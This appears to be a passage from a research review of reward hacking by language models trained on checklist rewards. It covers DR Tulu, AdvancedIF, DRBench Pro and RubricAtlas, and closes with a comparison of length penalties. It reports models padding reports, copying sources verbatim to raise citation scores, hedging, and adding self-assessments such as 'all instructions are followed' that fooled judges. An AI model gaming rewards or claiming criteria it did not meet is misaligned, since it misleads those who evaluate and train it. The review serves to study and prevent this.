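Other versions of the reward led to vagueness. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model added true but less relevant statements. Rewarding the share of supported claims led to broad, trivially true text, and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 42.2%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw something similar with medical lists, where a judge with simplified instructions gave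 high rewards to vague answers and to items that combined several diagnoses.

Even the successful version might not prevent hedged lists. It gives full reward to answers that express uncertainty, and a page naming C as the supplier doesn't contradict "the valve may have come from A, B, C, D or E". If a checklist also rewarded that sentence for mentioning C, the combined reward would still favour the list.

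An all-or-nothing reward also becomes harder to earn as reports get longer. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, a biography with 14 claims passes about half the time. A report with 200 claims would pass about once in 28,000 attempts, so in nearly every group all the reports would score zero, and the check would give GRPO no training signal. Scoring the share of good claims would make the scores differ again, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, that was the kind of reward models exploited with bland or irrelevant text.

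## Cases reported by developers who trained on checklists

Developers of research agents train on the real task, with web pages, citations and long reports, but they can rarely repeat a run with one thing changed because runs take so much computing. The final run of DR Tulu, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, took 70 days on 16 GPUs. Developers' accounts of hacking can therefore show that it happened, but usually not how often or why.

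DR Tulu is the most useful case because Shao and colleagues expected fixed checklists to encourage hacking and designed their training to respond to it. They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate about 16,000 worked examples of searching and answering, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that need long answers.

### How DR Tulu's checklists change during training

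Each question has its own checklist, which develops as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web or a collection of scientific papers for the question. A language model reads the top ten results and writes the initial criteria, which stay on the checklist throughout training. (About 4,000 of the questions came with ready-made checklists, so they skip this step.)
2. At each training step, the agent writes eight reports on the question. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, what the agent found while searching, and the current checklist. It then proposes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or new information that the checklist doesn't cover yet, and negative ones describe faults, including tricks for gaining reward.
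3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks all eight reports on the old and new criteria.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps at most five.

Here is how the last step might treat four criteria added to the bridge checklist, assuming yes-or-no marks:

| Added criterion | Reports that meet it, of eight | Standard deviation | Result |
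|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the deck began to twist | 4 | 0.50 | Ranked first |
| Copies long passages from its sources (negative) | 2 | 0.43 | Ranked second |
| Gives the wind speed | 1 | 0.33 | Ranked third |
| Mentions that the bridge fell in 1940 | 8 | 0 | Deleted |

Deleting the last criterion has no effect on training at that step, because GRPO ignores a criterion that every report meets. But the same rule deletes the criterion against copying once all eight reports copy, or once none do. If copying later returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. And if every report copies, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to add a criterion against it, because its instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to all the reports. The method therefore works best against a trick that only some of the reports use.

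The positive criteria could encourage padding. If one bridge report mentions how much steel the bridge contained and GPT-4.1 turns this into a criterion, that report gains points at the same training step. A report with more facts has more chances to gain points this way. GPT-4.1 is instructed to write criteria that separate good answers from poor ones, which should exclude most trivia, but a criterion can produce a large spread in marks without measuring anything useful.

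The initial criteria have a different weakness, because the instructions for writing them call for several precise requirements in each one. The most common error by Mahmoud and colleagues' judges was to give full credit when part of a criterion was unmet. DR Tulu's judge can give half marks, which should help, but only if it detects the unmet part.

### Copied passages and stray code

The hack that Shao and colleagues name is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. To see why copying pays, consider the citation reward, which is separate from the checklist score:

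citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real search result

For each cited claim, a language model decides whether the source supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether the source is relevant (1 or 0). The claim score combines these two marks:

claim score = (2 × support × relevance) ÷ (support + relevance)

A sentence copied from its source is certain to have full support, so it should score 1. A sentence that combines two papers in the agent's own words may get only partial support and score 0.67. If half the claims in a report score 0.67 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.83 and the citation reward is 0.90, compared with 1.00 for a report made of copied sentences. The copied report could be much less useful, because the reader wanted a comparison of the sources.

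Padding can also raise this reward, because a claim without a citation gets the full score if the judge decides that it doesn't need one. A report with eight well-supported claims and two unsupported ones averages 0.80. Adding ten truisms that need no citation would raise the average to 0.90 without fixing either unsupported claim.

Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of behaviour that negative criteria can identify and suppress. They don't say how often the agent copied or how much the criteria reduced it. Switching off the citation reward may also have reduced copying, because copying then earned no citation reward for two-thirds of the 4,000 steps. They switched the reward off at step 650, because it had levelled off and was slowing training, and switched it back on at step 3,350, when citation quality had dropped.

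Shao and colleagues measured a much smaller case. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial checklist had one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers consisted largely of Python code. The example printed in the paper loads a file of survey responses and computes how similar they are, as if the user had asked for a questionnaire. In the run with an evolving checklist, the checklist gained criteria penalizing irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code than in the run with the fixed checklist.

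So negative criteria written during training can discourage a fault that nobody anticipated. But the fixed checklist was about as weak as a checklist can be, and adding almost any sensible criterion might have improved it. It is also much easier to spot code in a survey paper than to tell that a report is three pages too long.

### What the checklists did to benchmark scores

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed checklist in 500-step runs on questions about scientific literature. The first was a general checklist, which was the same for every question. A language model wrote the other two kinds, using its own knowledge for the closed-book checklists and retrieved documents for the search-based ones.

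| Training checklist | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The general checklist asked for comprehensive coverage, thorough discussion, few factual errors and a coherent focus on the topic. The first two reward a report for containing more. Training on this checklist raised the ScholarQA score by 7.2 points, while the other three scores fell by 1.5 to 3.6. Shao and colleagues write that the trained model did worse than the starting model, but the two models' average scores are nearly equal.

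Other explanations fit the general checklist's result at least as well as coverage hacking does. ScholarQA's questions are about scientific literature, like the ones these runs trained on, and every checklist raised the ScholarQA score and lowered the ResearchQA score. Half of the ScholarQA score also comes from citation quality, which has its own training reward. In DR Tulu's full run, reinforcement learning raised the ScholarQA score by 16.0 points, of which 11.3 came from better citation precision and recall. Shao and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the shorter runs, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.2 points, if any, came from the general checklist.

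They attribute the advantage of search-based checklists to specific criteria, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B." A superficial mention can satisfy a vaguer criterion like "The response should discuss benchmarks." None of the general criteria were specific, compared with 22% of the closed-book ones, 56% of the search-based ones, and 52% of those added during training. Greater specificity should make echoing harder. But close to half of the search-based criteria made no specific claim, though some of those presumably concerned style or structure, where echoing is less of a problem.

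Adding criteria during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to a further 2 points, and the gain grew as training went on. There are no separate results for positive and negative criteria, so the gain may come from asking for newly found facts, from blocking tricks, or from both.

A weaker judge made little difference. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and marked the reports, 1,000 training steps raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did this work. The HealthBench score rose by 1.6 points. Plesner and colleagues got a worse result with the same judge on health questions, but their model answered without search and their checklists stayed fixed.

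All four benchmarks score reports against criteria that people wrote or checked, and those criteria could miss some of the same problems as the training checklists. A few of the component scores bear on padding. After reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's relevance score on ScholarQA rose from 91.0 to 98.8, and its readability score on DeepResearchBench rose from 39.5 to 42.4. It therefore shows no sign of the collapse in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, where relevance fell by a large amount. The relevance score is a rather blunt measure, though, since Qwen3-8B with search tools and no further training already scored 92.1.

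### A high training reward and unknown report lengths

Shao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B with and without the earlier stage of imitating worked examples. The model that skipped the imitation stage earned more training reward and searched much more, but scored far lower on the benchmarks.

Shao and colleagues offer several possible reasons, none of which they have tested. The benchmarks use other kinds of checklist and other judges, so the model may have learned to write reports that GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly. A weak starting model may also produce eight poor reports at a time, which the judge can then separate only by superficial features. The rewards aren't strictly comparable either, because GPT-4.1 writes the added criteria in response to each model's own reports. Among runs from the same starting model, benchmark scores usually did rise with reward.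 Reward is therefore a reasonable guide to progress within a run but a poor way to choose between runs.

The published training curves don't show whether DR Tulu's reports got longer. The curve for output length counts everything in the agent's context, including the pages and snippets that its tools returned. This total fell at first, rose slowly, and fell again after thousands of steps. A report could double in length while the total shrank, if the agent retrieved less text. Shao and colleagues suggest that the final decline came from the agent learning to stay within its limits on output and tool calls. The agent puts its report between answer tags, so counting the words between them at each training step would be an easy way to find out whether the reports grew.

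After training, DR Tulu's reports aren't unusually long. On ScholarQA, they were about 20% shorter than those of GPT-5 with search and less than a third as long as those of OpenAI Deep Research. All three systems earned almost the same score on the checklist part of the benchmark, between 91.5 and 92.4. DR Tulu evidently doesn't need extreme length to get high coverage, but without knowing how long its reports were before reinforcement learning, it's impossible to tell whether training made them longer or shorter.

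One of DR Tulu's printed reports shows how hard it is to recognise hacking from the text. The question is how a particular gene variant causes disease, and the context lists three main possibilities: a loss of function, a toxic gain of function, or a mutant protein that interferes with the normal one. The report calls a toxic gain of function the most likely but adds that the other two may contribute, so it names all three. It also cites the same source five times for the point that the disorders are inherited dominantly. This could be hedged enumeration and padding, but the report also ranks the possibilities, notes that no direct experiments on the variant were found, and describes experiments that would settle the question. An honest specialist might do the same, perhaps with less repetition.

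### Answers that mark themselves

Developers of chat models have described hacking more explicitly. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a checklist for each request. Early in the experiments, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it credit for them.

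Their examples show how this inflates an answer. One user asked for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model followed each joke with a note in brackets explaining which requirements it met, then revised one joke and reprinted the whole set more than once. Another user wanted an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The model wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation marks, and rewrote the text repeatedly until the printed example breaks off. The notes on the jokes are a form of echoing, because in them the model repeats the wording of the requirements and claims that its answer meets them.

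He and his colleagues trained the judge on verdicts by human experts, which raised its agreement with the experts from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every checklist. One required the response to be free of strange artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required it to be complete, with no last sentence cut off. They say that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that artifacts and overlong answers came back when they removed the criteria. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison, without counts of how many answers had artifacts. In the kindergarten example, the model trained with the added criteria gave just five jokes and no commentary, but all five mentioned a fruit or vegetable when the user had asked for only about half to do so.

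The added criteria had unusual force because of the reward. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast could cost it everything. Under a weighted average of nine equal criteria, the same boast would cost only a ninth of the score, and a model could earn that back elsewhere. He and colleagues tested both kinds of reward, along with an even mix of the two. The all-or-nothing reward gave an average of 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for the share of criteria met. (They report 55.7 for the mix, but its three category scores average only 52.8.)

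Nearly every long research report would score 0 under this reward, as it would under an all-or-nothing contradiction check. A developer could instead apply the veto to a few absence criteria and score the report on the weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets.

Wang and colleagues got a model to praise itself by adding a bonus for self-praise, but He and colleagues added no such bonus, so their judge must have been rewarding self-praise by mistake. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model trained on questions from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the checklist, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the question asked for.

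To measure the effect, the researchers searched for phrases that claimed correctness and had another model regrade the flagged answers. The new judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, and a claim of success alone didn't count. A similar rule could work for research reports, though it wouldn't stop padding, since padded text often contains a sentence the judge could quote. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of questions. The checklist can't rank these answers, so any length penalty or other extra reward determines which of them GRPO reinforces.

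Training on checklists can also have side effects when the model isn't obviously gaming them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on a large bank of checklists. The model beat its starting model on several open-ended writing and chat benchmarks, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. Some of Wang and colleagues' hacking models also scored lower on IFBench, but that doesn't show that hacking caused the drop here, since a change in writing style could also make a model break formatting instructions.

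Neither Llama 4 Maverick nor Rubicon-Preview was trained as a research agent in these projects, so their cases don't show how often agents that search and cite sources behave this way.

Training on a checklist can make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on some of the AdvancedIF requests, with criteria written by experts. After 50 steps, the average length of its answers to 81 test requests had fallen from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number that met every criterion had risen from 21 to 30. Many of these requests limit length or forbid certain content, so extra text is more likely to break a criterion than to meet one. The run was also short, and the training score declined in the last two passes over the data. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained a small chat model on generated checklists and raised its win rate by more than half, even after a correction for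 length.

### Other research agents

The developers of other research agents have published less about hacking. Zhu and colleagues do not mention growth in length, padding or echoing when they describe training *DEEPRUBRIC*, although their reward would seem to permit all three. No criterion can subtract points, and neither the checklist nor the added rewards for format, citations and searching penalise length.

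*DEEPRUBRIC* may have trained too briefly for problems to appear. It trained for 140 steps, compared with DR Tulu's 4,000, and half of the models that learned to hack in Wang and colleagues' experiments started hacking after step 140. The comparison is rough because steps in different projects cover different numbers of questions, but a lack of reported trouble after 140 steps is weak evidence that the design is safe. Zhu and colleagues found that their agent matched or beat DR Tulu on three benchmarks, which suggests that a developer might avoid some hacking by using better data and stopping earlier.

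*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* mentions reward hacking as a danger of noisy or incomplete checklists but does not report observing it. Its researchers had experts pick the report they preferred from each pair, then trained a model to write checklists that give the preferred report a higher score. If the experts disliked padding, the model could learn to write checklists that penalise it.

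Before the experts saw any reports, the researchers removed those with obvious factual errors and those that piled up material without coherent reasoning. They wanted close comparisons between good reports, which teach the checklist writer more about fine differences. However, this meant the experts never had the chance to reject the kind of report that a hacking agent might write. Including some padded reports in the comparisons would be an easy way to test whether they score lower on the resulting checklists.

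Warnings are easier to find than observed cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, warns that research agents may copy abstracts word for word or write long reports because they score higher. It recommends plagiarism detection to address copying and a length penalty to address long reports, but gives no example of an agent doing either. The clearest report of growing length in a related task is still from Goel and colleagues, whose model wrote research plans without search.

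*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes how hacking builds up when training runs in rounds. The model from each round helps produce the checklists for the next, so if it has learned to exploit superficial features, its checklists will tend to reward them and the next model will exploit them more. The warning signs are less varied output, increasingly polarised rewards and a fading training signal. Results were best after two or three rounds, and the paper proposes using reward polarisation to decide when to stop. These signs can show that training is going wrong, but a developer would still have to read the reports to learn whether the agent was padding, hedging, echoing or doing something else.

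## Comparisons of finished reports: does length or padding raise the score?

DR Tulu's published curves don't show whether its reports got longer during training, and most developers publish even less. But researchers can study the incentive to write longer reports without training a model, either by checking whether longer finished reports score higher or by changing a report's length and rescoring it. Most of the studies below used long reports by search agents, but a few used shorter answers written without search.

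### Length and score in two benchmarks

Sharma and colleagues compared length and score for three commercial research agents, each of which answered the 101 questions in their benchmark.

| Agent | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 0.677 |
| ChatGPT | 6,270 | 0.664 |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 0.566 |

Length correlated with score at about 0.20 to 0.28 within the Gemini reports and within the ChatGPT reports, and less within the Perplexity reports. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. These estimates are also imprecise, because with 101 reports, a measured correlation of 0.24 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.42.

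These figures compare one agent's reports on different questions, so differences between the questions also affect them. An agent might write more when there is plenty of published material, which would also make the checklist easier to satisfy. Or it might write more about questions that need several steps of reasoning. All three agents tended to score lower on those questions, so the correlation would then understate any benefit from length.

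Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score higher mainly because they contain more of what the checklists ask for. They add that judges could favour length even when marking one criterion at a time, and that only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same could distinguish the two explanations. Some of their criteria subtract points for irrelevance or verbosity, so padding should raise scores less here than on a checklist with no penalties.

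A longer report can also contain more mistakes and still score higher. Sharma and colleagues report 111 citations for Gemini at 81% accuracy and 31 for Perplexity at 90%, or about 21 inaccurate citations for Gemini and 3 for Perplexity.

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between length and score. Across 800 reports, produced by 16 systems on 50 expert-level tasks, the ordinary correlation between word count and score was −0.02 and the rank correlation was 0.10. Longer reports could score higher on some tasks and lower on others and still give an overall correlation near zero, so they also calculated the correlation for each task. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 tasks and outside that range on 14. With only 16 reports per task, chance alone would put roughly 23 tasks outside it.

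Sharma and colleagues' checklists are specific to each question, so one more fact can earn a fixed number of points, whereas *DEER* applies the same 101 items to every report and has the judge mark each item from 1 to 10. Some items check whether a component is present, and others how well the report handles it. For example, the introduction must give the topic, the problem and its significance, and also be specific and flow logically. Nine more pages would not raise a bridge report's marks on those items if its introduction were already good. The judge also receives an expert's list of what a report on that task should contain, so missing content still lowers the score, but an extra fact helps only if it raises the mark on a broader item.

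The score in this length analysis also leaves out *DEER*'s two measures of how well a report uses its sources. One of them partly depends on how many references a report cites, so longer reports might have scored higher on it.

On 45 reports, scores from five judges using this method correlated with experts' ratings at 0.73 on average, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the scores are mostly noise. But the analysis always compares different systems, some of which don't search. Reasoning models without search wrote better reports, by these measures, than similar models with search. If the models with search also wrote longer reports, their lower quality could hide a benefit from length within each system. Ruling this out would require comparing several reports by one system on the same task.

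### Why longer answers can win without a length bias

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* compares short answers to the same question, using 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models each answered without search at three levels of reasoning effort, and no human graded the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but this result is easy to misread, because the model that wrote more than twice as much scored no better overall.

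An invented example shows how both can be true. Two writers each answer the bridge question twice, and the checklist asks for four facts.

| Answer | Characters | Facts included | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse writer, first try | 200 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Terse writer, second try | 300 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Wordy writer, first try | 450 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Wordy writer, second try | 650 | 3 | 0.75 |

The rank correlation between length and score is 0.45, but both writers average 0.625. Each writer needs more words to include a third fact, so longer answers tend to score higher even though the judge counts only facts. The correlation alone could wrongly suggest that the judge rewards length. The paper treats this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

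The exam results include a more direct comparison. The terse model's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as it reasoned for longer, while the length of its answers hardly changed. At the highest effort, it scored 0.055 higher than the wordy model, with answers averaging 234 characters against the wordy model's 538. This is decent evidence that these judges didn't reward length. It rests on only two models, though, and a grader of 500-character exam answers has much less to read than a judge of a 7,000-word report.

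Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the differences. A longer answer could score slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few, which would leave the averages equal too.

The trap matters less for training than for measuring a judge's bias. GRPO compares reports by the same agent on the same question, which is like comparing two attempts by the terse writer. If the longer reports score higher because they contain one more useful fact, training with even an unbiased judge will make the agent write longer reports, at least until the extra text stops adding new facts.

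### Asking for 1,200 words

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed the length of research reports directly. Its benchmark measures almost only coverage. It starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links to related articles, and turns each link into a criterion. For a question on the history of roguelike video games, one criterion requires the report to state that the 1980 game Rogue gave the genre its name. The benchmark has 144 questions with about 300 criteria each, and a partly met criterion gets no credit. The overall score combines breadth, which is how well the report covers the main directions, and depth, which is how far it follows chains of related facts.

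Among commercial systems, length and score on this benchmark were only loosely related. Perplexity's research agent averaged 8,987 words and scored 46.1 out of 100, while Grok 4.5 averaged 1,732 words and scored 51.0. Across the nine commercial systems, the rank correlation between average length and average score is 0.28.

Huang and colleagues also ran seven models in the same research framework, with the same copy of Wikipedia, tools and budget. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.99. Reports ranged from 630 words for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 32.0, to 2,302 words for Qwen3.8 Max, which scored 47.9. Because a more capable model might write more because it finds more, they reran all seven on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words.

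| Model | Words | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 → 1,198 | 49.1 → 43.3 | 1 → 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 → 1,496 | 45.2 → 44.3 | 2 → 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 → 1,350 | 45.1 → 41.9 | 3 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 → 1,225 | 43.2 → 38.2 | 4 → 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 → 1,239 | 36.9 → 38.1 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 → 1,163 | 35.8 → 33.4 | 6 → 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 → 1,035 | 32.1 → 34.0 | 7 → 6 |

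The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17.0 points to 10.9, so differences in length probably explained part of it. They didn't explain all of it, because Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro still differed by 5.2 points at almost the same length. The change at the top of the ranking is hard to interpret because GLM 5.2, which came first, largely missed the target and wrote reports 25% longer than those of Qwen3.8 Max.

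Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by 47%, or about a thousand words, but its score fell by only 12%, or about six points. The shorter reports evidently kept most of the material that earned checklist points, although they came from new runs, so it's impossible to tell exactly which passages were dropped. Six points is a small gain for that much extra reading, but a training reward with no length penalty would still favor the longer reports.

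Asking for more words worked less reliably. Gemma's reports grew by 61% and gained 1.9 points, while Qwen3.7 Plus's grew by 32% and lost 2.4. Some of these changes may be noise, since each model wrote one report per question in each condition and the results have no error margins. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5 points after cutting only 15% of its words, which suggests the individual figures are rough.

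Extra text doesn't always satisfy more checklist items. On a question about the Horn & Hardart chain of vending-machine restaurants, GLM 5.2 wrote 2,214 words and scored 29.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 1,372 words and scored 45.5. GLM also searched more and used more tokens, some of them to revisit the same sources and expand the background.

Another part of *DRBench Pro* has the finding most relevant to training. On 24 questions, Huang and colleagues applied the checklists to everything the seven models had retrieved, and then to the reports. The reports failed to fully meet 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met. Most of the losses were facts further from the main subject. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the facts one link away from the starting article but only 46% of those three links away.

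Leaving those facts out may have been good editing. But an agent trained on this score could gain points without doing more research, by putting more of what it had retrieved into the report, as agents did in early trials of the business benchmark *DRBench*.

### Adding unrelated or repeated text

Shortening a report usually removes information as well as words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, did the opposite, adding text that should have earned nothing. (They are a different team from the one that built the CHERRL test bed.)

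The study drew its criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. It grouped reports on the same kind of subject, such as the operations of oil and gas producers, and identified questions that analysts repeatedly addressed. One such question is which capabilities give a company an advantage over comparable firms. To answer it fully, a report must name the capability, compare the company with named competitors, and explain what could sustain or erode the advantage. Each of these parts has several yes-or-no checks. Ten agents searched the web and wrote reports in Chinese on 98 tasks, and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored every report from 0 to 100.

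Longer reports scored higher with both judges. After adjustment for agent and task, reports twice as long scored about 6.4 points higher on average with the DeepSeek judge and 4.0 points higher with the GPT judge (9.2 and 5.7 points per unit of natural log length).

Both judges read the same reports, so differences in content can't explain why one slope is steeper. Either the DeepSeek judge gave too much credit to long reports, or the GPT judge missed some of what they contained. The gap between the judges' scores was also larger for agents that wrote more (correlation 0.82 across the ten agents). This is some of the better evidence that how much length raises the score depends on the judge, although it doesn't show which judge was right.

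Length also affected the comparison between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and came first overall. When Wang and colleagues compared only reports on the same task that were similar in length (within 20%), Claude won 52% of comparisons and GLM-5.3 won 60%. Claude still came first when they adjusted for length by regression instead, so it's unclear how much of its lead came from writing more.

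For the padding test, the researchers took 30 reports, from three agents on ten tasks, and made two versions of each that were 40% longer. One version added text from a different kind of financial research, and the other repeated the report's own paragraphs. Both judges then marked the whole reports again.

The DeepSeek judge scored the unchanged reports 2.5 points lower on average the second time, perhaps partly because the researchers had shortened the wording of some criteria. They therefore compared each padded report's score with a fresh score for the original. The last column below shows the expected gain if the extra words raised the score as much as the overall link between length and score suggests.

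| Judge | Added text | Change in points (95% interval) | Expected from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unrelated | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek | Repeated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 3.1 |
| GPT | Unrelated | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 1.9 |
| GPT | Repeated | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) | 1.9 |

All four intervals include zero, so the test detected no benefit from padding, but it could rule out only gains of more than about three points. The expected gain lies outside the interval only for repeated text with the DeepSeek judge. In the other three cases, the judge could be rewarding the extra words at the full rate without the test detecting it.

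Under the same scoring method, when the researchers deleted every passage that answered one analytical question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the GPT judge. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text changed about as much as they did when the judges marked the same report twice. So the null result for padding isn't due to a scoring method that is insensitive to content.

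Unrelated text may affect the score less under this method than under most training rewards. The judge first selects the passages that bear on each analytical question, then checks the criteria against those passages alone, so it should leave out a paragraph about another industry. The judges used to train *DR Tulu* and similar agents read the whole report without filtering it first.

### Random padding and the additions that training selects

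Longer reports can score higher on average even if random padding doesn't raise the score, because reports usually get longer by adding new material. In the add-a-claim condition, p is the chance that added text meets an open criterion, and it is close to zero for unrelated text. Repeated text helps only if the judge missed the fact the first time. The formula therefore predicts little or no gain from padding in *RubricAtlas*'s test, even if an agent could easily exploit the reward with better-chosen text.

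Suppose a report meets ten of twenty equally weighted criteria, and a writer adds eight paragraphs. If the paragraphs are unrelated to the question and each has a 1% chance of meeting one of the remaining criteria, the expected gain is 0.4 points out of 100. If the writer instead picks topics that checklists often include, and each paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting a different remaining criterion, the expected gain is 12 points for the same added length.

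The average effect of padding can be close to zero even when one kind of padding raises the score enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose there are ten kinds of padding, and one raises the score by 5 points while the other nine do nothing. A random mixture would raise the score by 0.5 points on average, far too little to detect with 30 reports. But training works by trial and error. Whenever the agent happened to write the kind that works, that report would tend to beat the others in its group, and GRPO would reinforce it.

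A better test would add plausible text on the right topic. *RubricAtlas* didn't try this, which Wang and colleagues list among their limitations. *Judging the Judges* did, but on general chat answers and with judges that compared two whole answers without a checklist. The researchers expanded 50 answers with more detail and elaboration but no new facts. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the longer versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the originals, at −0.12. The three judges that favoured the expansions also nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short. On-topic elaboration can therefore sway an otherwise competent judge, though it might have less effect on one marking specific criteria.

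The scoring of edited clinical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is closer to a checklist reward. What an addition said mattered more than its length, because answers gained points for naming a concrete item but not for naming only a topic.

Other researchers ask a model to exploit a checklist it can see. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a small model wrote checklists for 400 requests. GPT-4o then wrote answers meant to satisfy each checklist while staying weak on everything it left out, and rated those answers from 0 to 10. A low rating suggests that the checklist left room for a bad answer. *RubricArmor* also builds answers that satisfy a checklist but fail at the task, then confirms in a separate step that they have the defect. The attack in *Curse of Knowledge* allows only a few small edits to a flawed answer and must leave most of it unchanged.

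These attacks can find weaknesses in a checklist, but they don't measure how much an agent would gain from padding. The attacker can read the criteria, which a trained agent usually can't, and rewriting a whole answer changes many things at once.

An experiment on research reports could avoid both problems. A model would be given a few hundred questions with their checklists, then a new question and report without the checklist. It would add a fixed number of words to the report, written to score well. Other copies of the report would get the same number of words of unrelated text, or of on-topic text with no new claims. To imitate selection during training, the model could write eight versions of each addition and keep the one that the training judge scores highest.

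Reference judges would then mark the results with the checklist, and readers or other judges would compare them without it. If the chosen additions raised the checklist score but readers preferred the original, the gain would come from padding. If readers preferred the longer report, the additions would have been useful. The experiment would also need more reports than *RubricAtlas* used. With similar variation between reports, reducing the margin of error from about two points to one would take roughly 120 reports instead of 30.

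## Trials of length penalties and length limits

In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max gained about six points by writing roughly a thousand more words, and most training rewards would score the longer report higher. A length penalty deducts reward for those extra words, which supplies the term c that the add-a-claim condition otherwise lacks.

Suppose the penalty is 0.02 for every 100 words and the agent could add another 100-word paragraph. If the paragraph would raise the expected score by 0.01, adding it lowers the expected reward by 0.01, so training should remove it. If it would raise the expected score by 0.05, adding it raises the expected reward by 0.03, so training should keep it, even if the paragraph is trivia that happens to match a criterion.

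GRPO can discourage a useful paragraph even when it raises the expected reward. Suppose the paragraph has a 40% chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.125, for an expected gain of 0.05, and adds a length penalty of 0.02. If the other seven reports in the group tie, the report with the paragraph gets an advantage of +2.65 when it meets the criterion and −2.65 when it doesn't, which averages −0.53. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a net loss of 0.02 counts as much as a net gain of 0.105. The problem shrinks when the other reports' scores already vary. *Long-MDR* (2026), a research agent that handles images as well as text, avoids it by leaving out the division.

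### Four designs

A hard cap gives no reward to a report over the limit, or cuts off the excess text before scoring. A penalty past a threshold leaves short reports alone and charges for each further word:

reward = score − λ × max(0, length − threshold)

A band rewards text for staying close to a reference length. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, use this version, where r is the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference:

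length reward = 1 if r is between 0.8 and 1.2, otherwise exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) ÷ 0.8)

The fourth design compares each answer with others to the same question. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call their version Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3:

reward = score ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

Here is how each design might treat two reports on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, one with 1,000 words and a score of 0.70, the other with 2,000 words and a score of 0.80.

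| Design | Setting | 1,000 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hard cap | 1,500 words | 0.70 | 0 |
| Penalty past a threshold | 0.02 per 100 words after 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
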